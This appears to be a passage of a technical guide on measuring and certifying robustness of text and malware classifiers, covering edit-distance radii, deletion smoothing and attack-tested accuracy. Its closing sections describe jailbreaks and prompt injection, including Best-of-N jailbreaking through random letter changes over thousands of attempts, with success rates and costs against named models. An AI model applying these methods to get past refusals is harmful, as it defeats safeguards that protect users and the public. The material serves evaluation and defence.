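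How often a one-word change alters the correct label depends on the task and the length of the text. One word will rarely turn a news article about politics into one about sport, and a long film review can remain positive despite a hostile verb. The problem is worst in short messages where a single "not" reverses the meaning. For this reason, some researchers allow only synonym substitutions.

For programs, a radius measured in bytes includes files that no longer run and files that are no longer malicious. Huang and colleagues accept this, arguing that overestimating the attacker only makes the certificate stronger than it needs to be. That seems right for malware, since a detector does little harm by flagging a broken virus. The argument is less convincing for harmless programs, because a guarantee that a program will still be labeled "benign" after any 128 byte edits also covers edits that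 make it harmful, such as changing the address it downloads updates from.

A better distance measure would fully fix this only if it placed every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With a few labelled examples of each class, anyone who had the measure could always label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. With any lesser measure, there are some inputs for which a small radius leaves out harmless changes that the model may get wrong, while a large one includes changes that alter the correct label.

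### Does the attacker need to keep the change small?

A radius can also be too narrow. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit, and only some of them have any reason to make small changes:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | No convincing case found as of July 2018 |
| Any change that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
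| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and guards |
| Anything that carries the payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of the pirated match know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Some attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, but Gilmer and colleagues found no attacker who needed one.

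They also tried a less restrained attacker on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its radius of 0.3. An attack that changed only the background, by any amount, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well. This required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

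An attacker may not need to alter any inputs and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Robust models are often easier to attack this way because many have lower clean accuracy. At the average clean accuracies in Bunzel's survey, an attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 images would need about eight tries to find an error in a robust model and about twenty in an ordinary one.

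The stealth argument mostly does not apply to malware. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compare malware with a spam email that carries a bank's logo. The spammer wants a filter to miss the logo and the recipient to believe it, so the change has to stay small. A malware victim never looks at the program's bytes, and a large change is as useful to the attacker as a small one, provided the program still works.

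Attacker effort is a better argument for a byte radius. Huang and colleagues note that many attacks make one small edit after another, so the edit distance grows roughly in line with the number of steps, and the attacker has a reason to keep it down. They also ran a widely used set of malware-detection rules on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with a small edit.

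But bytes are a poor measure of effort across different kinds of attack. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add whole sections to a program automatically, while removing certain links to system functions requires the source code, which the attacker may not have. A large change may therefore be easy for an attacker who can't make a much smaller one.

Huang and colleagues' own tests show how far apart the radius and the attacks can be. Their best-known certificate, with 91% certified accuracy, has a radius of 128 bytes. They also ran five published attacks, on 500 malicious files, against an ordinary detector with no certificate:

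| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Files that evaded the ordinary detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HField | Header fields that don't affect the program | 17 bytes | 0.6% |
| HDOS | Header bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0% |
| Disp | Moves blocks of code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% |
| Slack | Fills unused gaps with crafted bytes | 34.7 KB | 57.9% |
| GAMMA | Appends sections copied from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% |

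(The Disp and Slack attackers had full access to the detector, and the others could only query it.)

The two attacks that typically fit inside the radius almost never worked, even without a defence. The most successful attack, GAMMA, made changes about 16,000 times larger than the radius, so the certificate would not help a buyer facing it. Huang and colleagues say that attacks this large arguably fall outside their threat model, and they describe an edit-distance limit as a step towards a realistic one.

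A fixed radius limits some attackers who write text but not others. A spammer who deliberately misspells "viagra" has to keep the edit small, because the customer still has to read the word. Gilmer and colleagues cite a filter built to withstand such misspellings as a good example of research based on a real attack. A spammer who doesn't need that wording can write a new message from scratch, which leaves no original to measure a distance from.

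### Can a buyer still compare models?

An unrealistic radius can still be a fair test if it is the same for every model. For text and code, the main difficulty is the unit used to measure the radius. Changing "likes" to "hates" takes one word edit but three letter edits, so a radius of one word allows a change that a radius of two letters excludes.

Huang and colleagues tested some versions of their detector that count edits in bytes and others that count them in machine instructions. At the same deletion setting, both had a median certified radius of 137. An instruction often takes several bytes, so 137 instruction edits can alter much more of a program than 137 byte edits. File length also matters, because 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of the typical file in that test.

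A supplier may instead quote the number of altered inputs that a certificate covers. Huang and colleagues calculate that a 128-byte certificate for a 10 KB file covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, but it does not cover any file to which an attacker has added two megabytes.

A fair ranking at one radius may also not hold for other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues recount that the researchers who introduced the fixed-radius measure meant it as an easily scored toy problem, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best methods were essentially optimising the measure itself, and didn't seem to carry over. In the malware tests, the Slack attack succeeded on the 500 files 57.9% of the time against the ordinary detector and 85.3% against a smoothed detector with edit-distance certificates. On a second collection of malware, the ordinary detector did worse, with the attack succeeding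 96.0% of the time against it and 43.9% against the smoothed one. A buyer couldn't have predicted which detector would do better from knowing which one had a certificate.

### Minimal requirement or wrong test?

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that security research should start from a real system and the people who attack it. They found the same fixed-radius rules in well over fifty papers, but knew of no applied work that had analysed the threats to a real system and then used these rules to secure it. A common justification for the rules was that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

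Their argument assumes that the attacker has options outside the radius that are at least as easy as those inside it. It also applies only to research that claims to improve security, and they accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for other reasons.

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness within a fixed radius is a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security is critical, because a model that fails after a tiny change isn't ready for such use, whatever else an attacker might do. They concede that the radius restricts attackers in ways that reality doesn't, and that it gives them complete control over the input, which many real attackers lack.

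For this to hold, the attacker must be able to submit the altered inputs, and the alterations must not change the correct labels. Mangal and colleagues formalize the label condition by requiring that inputs with different correct labels be at least two radii apart and that the correct label stay the same within one radius of any input. Under those conditions, no attack within the radius can reduce the model's expected accuracy below its expected certified accuracy.

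Small changes to photographs probably meet these conditions. "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" don't, because they are one edit apart and a radius of 1 requires at least two edits between them. An embedding radius fails because the attacker can't submit most of the points it covers. A byte radius has some of both problems. Even where the conditions hold, a buyer can use a minimal requirement only to reject a model, not as a reason to trust one.

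Mangal and colleagues make the stronger argument that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. A second model could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once, and a proof that relied on the judge would be worthless. Abandoning distances might therefore rule out proofs. For programs, this problem can be at least partly solved. Gimenez and colleagues list the transformations available to an attacker, put no limit on how often the attacker uses them, and prove that no combination can evade a suitable detector. The proof covers only the listed transformations, so someone has to update the list as attackers learn new methods.

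Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, helped introduce the fixed-radius measure. Giving his own view in the same paper, he argues that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily and repeat them, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a robust model was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

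For text and programs, Gilmer and colleagues have the better case. The minimal-requirement argument depends on conditions that often don't hold there, and spammers and malware authors, the attackers whose methods are best documented, don't have to stay close to an original.

### A test for any radius

A reader can check a radius with five questions, most of which need no access to the model:

1. Can the attacker submit what the radius covers? Ask the supplier for a few altered inputs from inside it, as readable text or running programs. If the supplier can't produce any, the figure doesn't describe an attack.
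2. Can a person change the correct label without leaving the radius? Give someone twenty test inputs and ask them to try. If they often succeed, the radius is too wide, and a high score partly measures errors.
3. What would the attacker lose by making the change ten times larger? If the answer is nothing, the radius is too narrow to count as a limit.
4. How large are the attacks already in use against this kind of system, measured in the same unit? Attacks larger than the radius need a separate test.
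5. Do the competing figures use the same unit, the same permitted edits and the same test inputs? If they don't, the larger radius may belong to the weaker model.

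## Measuring and certifying robustness to small text edits

A robustness figure with a radius counted in edits can describe a real limit on attackers who have to stay close to an original text, such as someone trying to get a false news story past a filter with its claims intact.

To produce a fixed-radius robustness figure, a tester has to decide what counts as one edit, which kinds of edit the attacker may make, how many edits are allowed, and whether they must preserve meaning. Suppliers who make different choices can quote the same radius for very different guarantees.

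### Units, operations and budgets

The radius can be counted in characters, words or tokens (the words or word fragments into which a language model splits text). *CERT-ED* (2024), which certifies text classifiers against any kind of word edit, splits the text at spaces and counts words. The underlying model splits the same text into tokens, but this doesn't affect the radius, which counts the attacker's word edits.

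With one word edit, an attacker can replace a word with any string, so "refinance" can become "ref1nance" or "giraffe". Inserting a space to make "ref inance" is one character edit but two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. No single-character edit requires more than two word edits, so a radius of six word edits covers any three character edits.

Many certificates use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, so they cover only substitutions. RanMASK, the main baseline in *CERT-ED*, gives certificates of this kind. They no longer apply once a single word is inserted, and published attacks insert words. In an example from *CERT-ED*, an attack called Clare got a spam message past an unprotected model by inserting two words. The protected model had a certified radius of three for that message.

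A supplier's claim to cover insertions also needs checking. *Text-CRS* presents another method and claims that it certifies limited insertions and deletions, but *CERT-ED* calculates that the method's certificates have an edit-distance radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

The edit budget can be a fixed number of edits or a share of the text's length. Six words are 16% of a 38-word news summary but under 2% of a 385-word article. An attacker who can change 5% of the words can change about two in the summary and 19 in the article. Published certificates usually give a fixed number, which a buyer can divide by the length of their own texts to find the share it covers.

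### Synonym lists

To keep edits from changing a text's meaning, researchers usually let the attacker replace a word only with a listed synonym. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used interval bound propagation to certify classifiers against such swaps. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) describe this technique and its limits in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*.

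Take the two-number embeddings from the previous section, with "likes" at (1.0, 0.2) and "loves" at (1.3, 0.6), and suppose these two words are listed as synonyms. The certifier draws the smallest box that contains both, so the first number lies between 1.0 and 1.3 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. If the network's next step is to double the first number and subtract the second, the result lies between

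2 × 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and 2 × 1.3 − 0.2 = 2.4

The words themselves give 1.8 and 2.0, so the range is wider than necessary. The extra width keeps the guarantee valid but can prevent the certifier from certifying some robust inputs. The certifier carries these ranges through every layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no permitted swap can change the prediction.

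Each word has its own box, so the proof covers swaps at every position at once. If 20 words in a review have five synonyms each, the proof covers 6²⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) versions of the review. The proof uses no sampling, so it has no error probability.

The lists have to be short. If the attacker could use any word in any position, every box would contain the whole vocabulary, and the certifier would have to prove that all texts of that length get the same label. The method also needs a fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Synonym certificates and edit-distance certificates therefore leave out different attacks:

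| Attack | Synonym-list certificate | Edit-distance certificate, radius 6 words |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 20 words with listed synonyms | Covered | Not covered |
| Replace one word with an unlisted word | Not covered | Covered |
| Misspell one word | Not covered | Covered |
| Insert one harmless word | Not covered | Covered |
| Reword the whole text | Not covered | Not covered |

A synonym certificate also depends on the quality of its synonym list. "Cool" may be a fair synonym for "cold" in a weather report, but the two words mean different things when they describe an actor's performance. An edit-distance certificate doesn't require edits to preserve meaning, so it also covers edits that change the correct label, such as replacing "likes" with "hates".

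### Deriving the deletion certificate

The main edit-distance certificates for text come from randomized smoothing by deletion, which Huang and colleagues introduced as RS-Del for malware detectors. The tester makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes each word in each copy independently with probability p. The base classifier labels each shortened copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. At p = 0.9, each copy of a 228-word email keeps about 23 words.

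Let μ be the winning label's share of the vote on the original text, and suppose an attacker substitutes r words. To see how far the share can fall, imagine that the tester uses the same random deletions for the original and the altered text:

1. Each substituted word disappears with probability p, so all r of them disappear with probability pʳ.
2. When they all disappear, the two texts leave exactly the same words behind, and the base classifier gives both the same label.
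3. In the remaining 1 − pʳ of cases, at least one substituted word survives. The proof assumes the worst, that all of these copies voted for the winner before the attack and vote against it afterwards.

The vote share therefore falls by at most 1 − pʳ:

share after r substitutions ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ) = μ − 1 + pʳ

The prediction holds while μ − 1 + pʳ stays at or above one half. Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius:

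r = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log p ⌋

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the guaranteed share falls like this:

| Words substituted | pʳ | Guaranteed vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

The certified radius is 5. As with Gaussian smoothing, the tester doesn't know μ exactly and uses a lower confidence bound from the sampled votes.

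The formula guarantees even a unanimous vote (μ = 1) only while pʳ is at least one half, so the radius can't exceed 3 words at p = 0.8, 6 at p = 0.9, 13 at p = 0.95 or 68 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.5 the limit is exactly 1, but certifying that radius would require proof that the vote is unanimous. No finite sample can provide this, so the certified radius is always 0. A buyer can quickly check a quoted radius against these limits if the supplier states the deletion rate.

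### Insertions, deletions and more than two labels

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound, μ − 1 + pʳ, holds for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. Although the method only deletes words, the bound covers all three kinds of edit because the proof relies only on the fact that deletion often reduces two similar texts to the same remaining words.

Substitutions are the worst case, and the general radius of 5 has to allow for them. If the attacker only inserts words, then with probability pʳ all the inserted words disappear and the vote goes as it did before, so the share is at least pʳ × μ. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this stays above one half for up to 6 insertions. If the attacker only removes words, the share is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ, which stays above one half for up to 21 removals.

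Suppliers who quote one of these larger, specialised radii may confuse insertions with deletions. *CERT-ED* lists the two radii the other way round, because it certifies the text that the model receives and covers the texts it could have been before the attack. The directions given here apply when a tester certifies unaltered test texts, as for a certified accuracy. The radius for all three operations is the same either way.

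RS-Del's own experiments had two labels, "malicious" and "benign". *CERT-ED* extends the certificate to more labels by using an upper bound μ′ on the runner-up's share:

r = ⌊ log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p ⌋

This gives the same radius as before when there are two labels, but it can give a larger one when there are more. If the winner has 70% of the vote and the runner-up has 10%, the radius at p = 0.9 is 3 words, while the one-half rule would give 2.

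### Results on news, reviews and email

*CERT-ED* reports tests of the method on five English datasets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019, far smaller than current chatbots. At a deletion rate of 90% the results are:

| Dataset and task | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, smoothed model | Median certified radius (words) |
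|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 |

The film reviews have the smallest radius and lose the most accuracy, although they are about as long as the emails. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, and without them the remaining words may not be enough to identify it. Spam and unreliable news have recognisable features throughout the text, so a classifier can identify them from a tenth of the words.

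AG-News and IMDB are standard tests, but hardly anyone has a reason to attack a news-topic classifier. The spam and unreliable-news datasets are included because attackers might plausibly target such systems, so their results matter most to a buyer. Those results are also more encouraging, although six words is only 2.6% of an average email.

The largest radius the method can give at this deletion rate is six words, so at least half of the emails have the maximum. Raising the rate to 95% increases the median radius for spam to 10 words, with accuracy at 97.8%. At 99% the median is 25 words, but accuracy falls to 84.2%. Such high rates don't work for short texts. On AG-News, a 99% deletion rate gives 25% accuracy, the same as guessing among four topics, and leaves about two thirds of the copies of an average summary with no words.

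The certificates have a lower confidence level than those for images. *CERT-ED* uses 4,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 95%, while the usual minimum for image certificates is 99.9%. At 95%, up to 380 of the certificates for the 7,600 articles in the AG-News test set could be false on average. A supplier can fix this by using more copies or a stricter level, which usually reduces the radius only slightly or not at all.

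Like Gaussian smoothing, the method works in principle with any base classifier, including one rented over the internet. But certifying each text takes 5,000 calls to the model, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it. The base classifiers were also trained on texts with missing words, and a model without that training may do much worse.

### Thirty orders of magnitude, or five words

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 460-word review keeps about 46 words, more than the classifier probably needs, while a 40-word review keeps only four. AdaptDel, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, raises the rate for longer texts:

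deletion rate = max(p₀, 1 − k / length)

Here p₀ is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. For the IMDB reviews, with p₀ = 90% and k = 23, a 100-word review has the minimum rate of 90%, a 460-word review has 95% and a 920-word review has 97.5%.

This complicates the proof because an attacker who inserts or removes words changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate, so the original and edited texts no longer lose words at the same rate. AdaptDel's certifier checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r, and certifies r only if the winning class stays ahead in all of them. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length and searches for the number of words to keep in each group that gives the largest radius.

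The headline result is an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the median size of the certified region, the number of different texts that a certificate covers. That number grows extremely fast with the radius. For a text of n words and a vocabulary of V words, the number of ways to substitute exactly r words is

C(n, r) × (V − 1)ʳ

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of n. For a 228-word email and a vocabulary of 50,265, the size that both papers assume:

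| Words substituted | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁷ |
| 2 | about 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | about 10³⁹ |
| 11 | about 10⁷⁰ |

Each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to about five more edited words, from 6 to 11 in an email of 228. Counting insertions and deletions as well barely changes this. Five more words is a real improvement because it nearly doubles the radius, but a buyer who reads "30 orders of magnitude" will probably imagine something much larger. *CERT-ED* also claims that its certificates on SatNews cover up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's, which by the same arithmetic is a difference of less than two words.

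The comparison also overstates AdaptDel+'s advantage. The large gains occur on only two of the four datasets, SpamAssassin and LUN. They are measured against CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, where the ceiling of six words limits its results. On SpamAssassin, the median region grows from 10³⁸·⁷ to 10⁷²·⁷ texts, but CERT-ED at 95% reaches 10⁶⁷·⁰ and has a higher clean accuracy than AdaptDel+ (97.8% against 96.9%). When AdaptDel's minimum rate is also 95%, its median region is 10⁶⁹·⁸, a lead over CERT-ED of less than one word. On the IMDB reviews, neither adaptive version improves the median by more than a fraction of a word.

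Adapting the rate to the length does help long texts, and on IMDB it raises the mean radius from 2.35 to 2.86 words. (A reader who looks up these figures should know that the main results table in Huang and colleagues' paper seems to have two wrong labels. The SpamAssassin results appear under "Yelp" and the IMDB results under "SpamAssassin", as a comparison with the paper's other tables shows.)

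### A character certificate without sampling

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives a deterministic certificate that covers character insertions, deletions and substitutions. It limits how much a single edit can change the gap between two labels' scores.

Suppose a classifier gives a news summary a score of 4.1 for "sport" and 1.7 for "business", its closest rival. The gap is 2.4. If one character edit can never change this gap by more than 1, then two edits leave at least 0.4, and "sport" stays ahead. In general, if G is the most that one edit can change the gap,

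certified radius = ⌊ gap / G ⌋

with the smallest result over all rival labels. G is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

The certifier calculates a value for G by multiplying together a limit for each layer of the network. In the embedding layer, a substitution replaces one character's embedding with another, while an insertion adds an entire embedding. This layer's limit is therefore the larger of the greatest distance between any two embeddings and the greatest length of any single embedding. Later layers output sequences of real numbers, which edit distance can't compare, so the proof uses a related distance that reduces to edit distance for ordinary text.

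Multiplying the worst cases for each layer gives a pessimistic result, because one edit is unlikely to have the worst possible effect on every layer. To keep G small, Abad Rocamora and colleagues train the network so that G equals 1. The method currently works only for convolutional classifiers, an older and simpler design than RoBERTa.

On AG-News, LipsLev verifies 38.80% of the articles at a distance of one character and 13.93% at two. It needs only one run of the model to certify a text, which makes it 10,000 to 10 million times faster than the methods the paper compares it with.

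At a distance of one, a tester can instead try every possible edit. A 200-character message written with a 60-character alphabet has only about 24,000 versions within one edit, and a computer can run a small classifier on all of them. This gives the exact robust accuracy on the tested messages rather than bounds on it. At a distance of two, there are hundreds of millions of versions, and LipsLev's speed starts to matter.

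*CERT-ED* reports its AG-News results in words, but they can be roughly compared with LipsLev's. At a deletion rate of 80%, the median radius is two words and 93.3% of the labels are correct. So at least 43% of the articles have both a correct label and a radius of at least two words, which is enough to cover any single-character edit. That is slightly more than LipsLev's 38.80%, and the two-word radius also covers much larger changes, such as two entirely new words. LipsLev's certificates, however, have no error probability and take almost no time to compute.

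### Attack results and how they can mislead

Certificates for text are small, so suppliers will often quote attack-tested accuracy instead. Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks on 200 film reviews from IMDB. They compared CERT-ED with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that adds noise to embeddings:

| Attack | What it edits | Accuracy, FreeLB | Accuracy, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
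| None | – | 94% | about 88% |
| BAE-I | Whole words, including insertions | 73% | 69% |
| Clare | Whole words, including insertions | 73.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters within words | 48.5% | 54% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words with similar ones | 10% | 53% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words with similar ones | 6% | 58% |

A supplier of the FreeLB model who ran only BAE-I and Clare could report 73% accuracy and claim to beat CERT-ED. But an attacker with all five methods would reduce FreeLB's accuracy to at most 6% and CERT-ED's to at most 53%. AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED in these tests, so its larger certificates didn't make it noticeably harder to attack.

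Time limits can also raise a score. *CERT-ED* counts an attack as a failure if it runs for more than ten minutes on one text. On the long SatNews articles, every Clare attack on the two smoothed models ran out of time, so the published accuracy of CERT-ED under Clare is 93.2%, the same as its clean accuracy. This result shows that smoothing makes the attack slow, but not whether the attack would have succeeded with more time.

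The same ten-minute limit can favour the slower model. CERT-ED runs about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attacker can query it more times before the limit. On AG-News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries per text to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. Accuracy under attack was 67.9% for CERT-ED and 77.3% for RanMASK, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference is due to the extra queries. A fair test allows the same number of queries to every model and reports the share of attacks that timed out.

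### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Attack-tested accuracy can only be too high for images at the customary radius, but for text it can also be too low, because an edit may change the correct label. If an attack changes "not bad" to "bad" in a short review and the model switches to "negative", the test counts this as an error even though the model is right. A supplier's model that handles such edits correctly then looks worse than one that ignores them.

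The tests of CERT-ED and AdaptDel score every altered text against the original text's label. The word-swapping attacks use a similarity measure to choose replacements, but this doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct for the altered text.

The most direct check is to have several people label a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with some unaltered texts, without seeing the originals. The unaltered texts show how often the raters disagree with the official labels even without edits. A second group can compare each altered text with its original and judge whether the meaning is the same, which matters if the attacker has a particular message to deliver.

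For example, suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack breaks 400 of them. The reported attack success rate is 42% and the attack-tested accuracy is 55%. Raters look at 100 of the 400 and find that the original label no longer fits 40 of them. If the same share holds for all 400, only about 240 of the successes are valid, which gives a success rate of 25% and an accuracy of 71%. Because the raters checked only 100 texts, the success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 21% to 29%.

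Even the 71% figure needs another test, because the attack stopped at the first edit that changed the prediction. In the 160 or so cases where that edit was invalid, it never searched for a valid one. The tester should rerun the attack with a stricter meaning constraint, so that it keeps searching after an invalid edit.

Human raters are too slow to check every edit during a search, so attacks use an automatic similarity score. A typical one turns the original and edited texts into lists of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The attack rejects any edit that scores below a threshold.

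The similarity threshold is easy to set too low. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so a model trained on word patterns can give "a good film" and "a bad film" a high similarity score. Testers can calibrate the threshold by having people rate edits at several scores, then choosing the lowest one at which raters nearly always accept the result. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues applied stricter constraints to published attacks, and success rates fell. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say these findings also led designers of later attacks to limit the edit distance.

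A stricter threshold makes a model look more robust, so a supplier has a reason to set it too high. If the threshold rejects edits that people would accept, the attack misses real errors and the reported accuracy is too high. A buyer should ask for the threshold, the human ratings it is based on, and a few dozen altered texts from each side of it. Reading those texts takes less than an hour and needs no technical knowledge.

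## Measuring robustness when the attacker can rewrite the text and retry

An edit-distance radius can't describe attackers who want a chat model to explain how to make a weapon, because they have no original text to keep. They can word the request however they like, at any length, and try again if the model refuses. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, add that these attackers have no reason to hide their changes either. Some attacks attach an obvious string of nonsense that can be longer than the request itself.

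Agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files, have the same problem. Many read web pages and messages from strangers, where an attacker can plant instructions in whatever words work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish this attack, called prompt injection, from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do something its designers forbade. Someone trying to get past a content filter can also reword a message freely if they care about its effect and not its exact wording.

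With no radius to quote, a tester has to state the rest of the threat model, how many attempts the attacker gets, and who or what judges success. A usable figure might read: "Within 15 attempts, attackers who saw only the agent's replies got it to forward a private file in 2% of test scenarios, according to a program that checked the outbox." The percentage is

**Success within k attempts** = count[ targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds ] / count[ targets ]

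where a target is one forbidden request or one agent task. This is a union success rate, taken over repeated attempts instead of different attacks.

"Success at k" sometimes means that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this definition, which measures how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds on all of ten independent attempts only 35% of the time, but it almost certainly succeeds at least once, which is all that matters to an attacker who needs one success.

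### A 1% rate after 100 attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, averaged across targets. If every attempt on every target has the same independent 1% chance, 100 attempts on a target all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the attacker succeeds on about 63% of targets. If instead the attack always works on one target in a hundred and never on the rest, the attacker succeeds on 1% of targets, whether they make one attempt on each or 10,000.

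Most real systems are somewhere in between:

| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half never fail | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in ten has a 10% chance, the rest never fail | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred always fails, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

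A buyer who knows only the average can't tell which row applies. The equal-chances formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, always gives the highest result for a given average, so it is a cautious estimate if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The bottom row is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who doesn't care which target they break can try each of the hundred once and is certain to find the weak one.

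A supplier who has stored every attempt doesn't need a new test for each budget. If 3 of 100 stored attempts on a target succeeded, the chance that 10 of them picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = 27%

and averaging this over all targets gives one point on the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that the result describes a real attacker only if the attempts are genuinely different. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt has faced one attempt, however often the tester repeats it. The paper recommends a simple check, which is to count the distinct replies per target and divide by the number of attempts. In its main tests the median was between 0.97 and 1.00.

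### Measured curves

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured how attack success grows over thousands of attempts. The attack program took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and randomly changed their letters and capitalization. It made up to 10,000 attempts per request, stopping when the model gave a harmful answer. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, asking once in plain words worked for one of the 159 requests (0.6%). The altered requests succeeded in 41% of cases within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

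Some requests are far harder to break than others, so the attack success rate rises much more slowly than it would if all were equally easy. In that case, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would have meant 99.5% within 1,000. Early attempts are also cheap. Against GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost $9 and reached a 50% success rate.

An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker changes between attempts. Within 500 attempts against GPT-4o, altered requests succeeded on 56% of targets, 22 times the rate for repeating the plain request. Plain repetition may be enough against a weaker model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, which refused all 50 when asked once. When they repeated each request verbatim 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

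Curves for different attacks can cross, as robustness curves for images do. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random spelling changes with a program trained to write attacks, both against GPT-4.1-mini. The trained program did better on the first attempt, so a supplier who tested only one attempt per request would have judged it the more dangerous attack. But the spelling changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and within 1,000 attempts they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program.

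An attempt count can also leave out most of the attacker's work. One automated attack in Nguyen and colleagues' test sent a single final prompt per request, but only after 250 rounds of search with 512 candidates in each. Counting only final prompts makes this attack appear to take no more work than asking once.

### Predicting larger budgets

Making thousands of attempts on every target takes a lot of compute, so testers try to predict the results of large budgets from small ones. The obvious method is unreliable for hard targets. It measures each target's success rate p over 100 attempts and predicts the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A target with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of yielding no successes in 100 attempts, in which case the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. In fact, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 99%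 of the time. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this method's predictions differed from the measured rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage points on average.

They instead fit a curve to the spread of success rates across targets and calculate

success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

where n is the tested budget, N is the larger one, and α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means that many targets have rates close to zero. If the attacker succeeds on 80% of targets within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.4 = 92%. The average error was 1.7 points. (The paper's text says at one point that a small α means fast growth, but its formula gives the opposite.)

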